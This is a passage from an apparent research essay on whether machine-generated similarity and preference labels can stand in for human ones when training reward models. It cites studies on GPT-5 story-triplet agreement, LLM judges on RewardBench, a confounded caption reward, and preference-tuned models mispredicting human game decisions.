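People's judgments carried over to photographs but not to the closely related question. Versions of the models trained on true outcomes from both tasks did well on each, so the models could learn both, and the problem was the range of the training data. These models had at most 7 billion parameters, and larger ones might generalize further.

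The judgments were about stability rather than similarity, and triplets might shape a representation more broadly, but the result is a reason not to assume that they would. If people compare only paths in a kitchen, the robot may not learn how they would compare paths in a workshop.

### Letting a model answer the questions

A model could also stand in for the annotators, as the teacher did for AligNet's synthetic triplets. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal D K and Hatzel, 2026) tested this with short stories. Two people read each of 100 triplets and said which of two stories was closer to a third. They agreed with each other 86% of the time, and GPT-5 agreed with them 81% of the time.

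If all errors were independent, those figures would imply an error rate of about 8% for each person and 13% for GPT-5. By the earlier formula, about 1.4 GPT-5 answers would then provide as many useful bits as one human answer, and they would cost much less. But a model tends to repeat the same mistakes, so collecting more of its answers doesn't correct them.

GPT-5's agreement rose to 92.8% on the triplets where its reported confidence was highest. A project could accept those answers and pay people to judge the rest, although a new model may learn least from the confident answers. Machine-made triplets also contain only information that some model already represents. They may help train a small robot network, but they would add little to a reward model built on the same large model that produced them.

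Thennal D K and Hatzel also trained a small language model on machine-generated similarity judgments, using the Bradley-Terry formula. The model agreed with people 77% of the time. It predicts which story is closer to another, not which one people would prefer. A search for 2025 and 2026 studies that trained a language-model reward model on human similarity judgments found none; this study was the closest match.

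Machine-made preference labels are already common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the cost of preference data led researchers to use language models as judges. Without task-specific training, GPT-4o was 84.6% accurate on RewardBench, nearly the same accuracy as GRAM. For preferences that most people share, a machine can therefore replace many human labels and many triplets.

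A model trained on such labels can still learn the wrong preference if the pairs differ in irrelevant ways. Li and colleagues treated captions written by people as better than captions written by a model. The resulting reward was right only 36% of the time on a benchmark where guessing gives 50%, because the captions also differed in length and style.

Machine judges' answers may also reflect what people approve of instead of what they would choose. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared models before and after preference tuning on how well they predicted 10,050 human decisions in multi-round games. The untuned model predicted better in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, the tuned models predicted better about four times as often as the untuned ones. The researchers think tuned models miss how people react to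 what has already happened, for example by retaliating. A tuned model might similarly misjudge what a mug's owner wants after the robot has spilled coffee on the laptop.

A model can guess which paths most people would pair, but it can't know what one owner wants today unless the owner reveals it.
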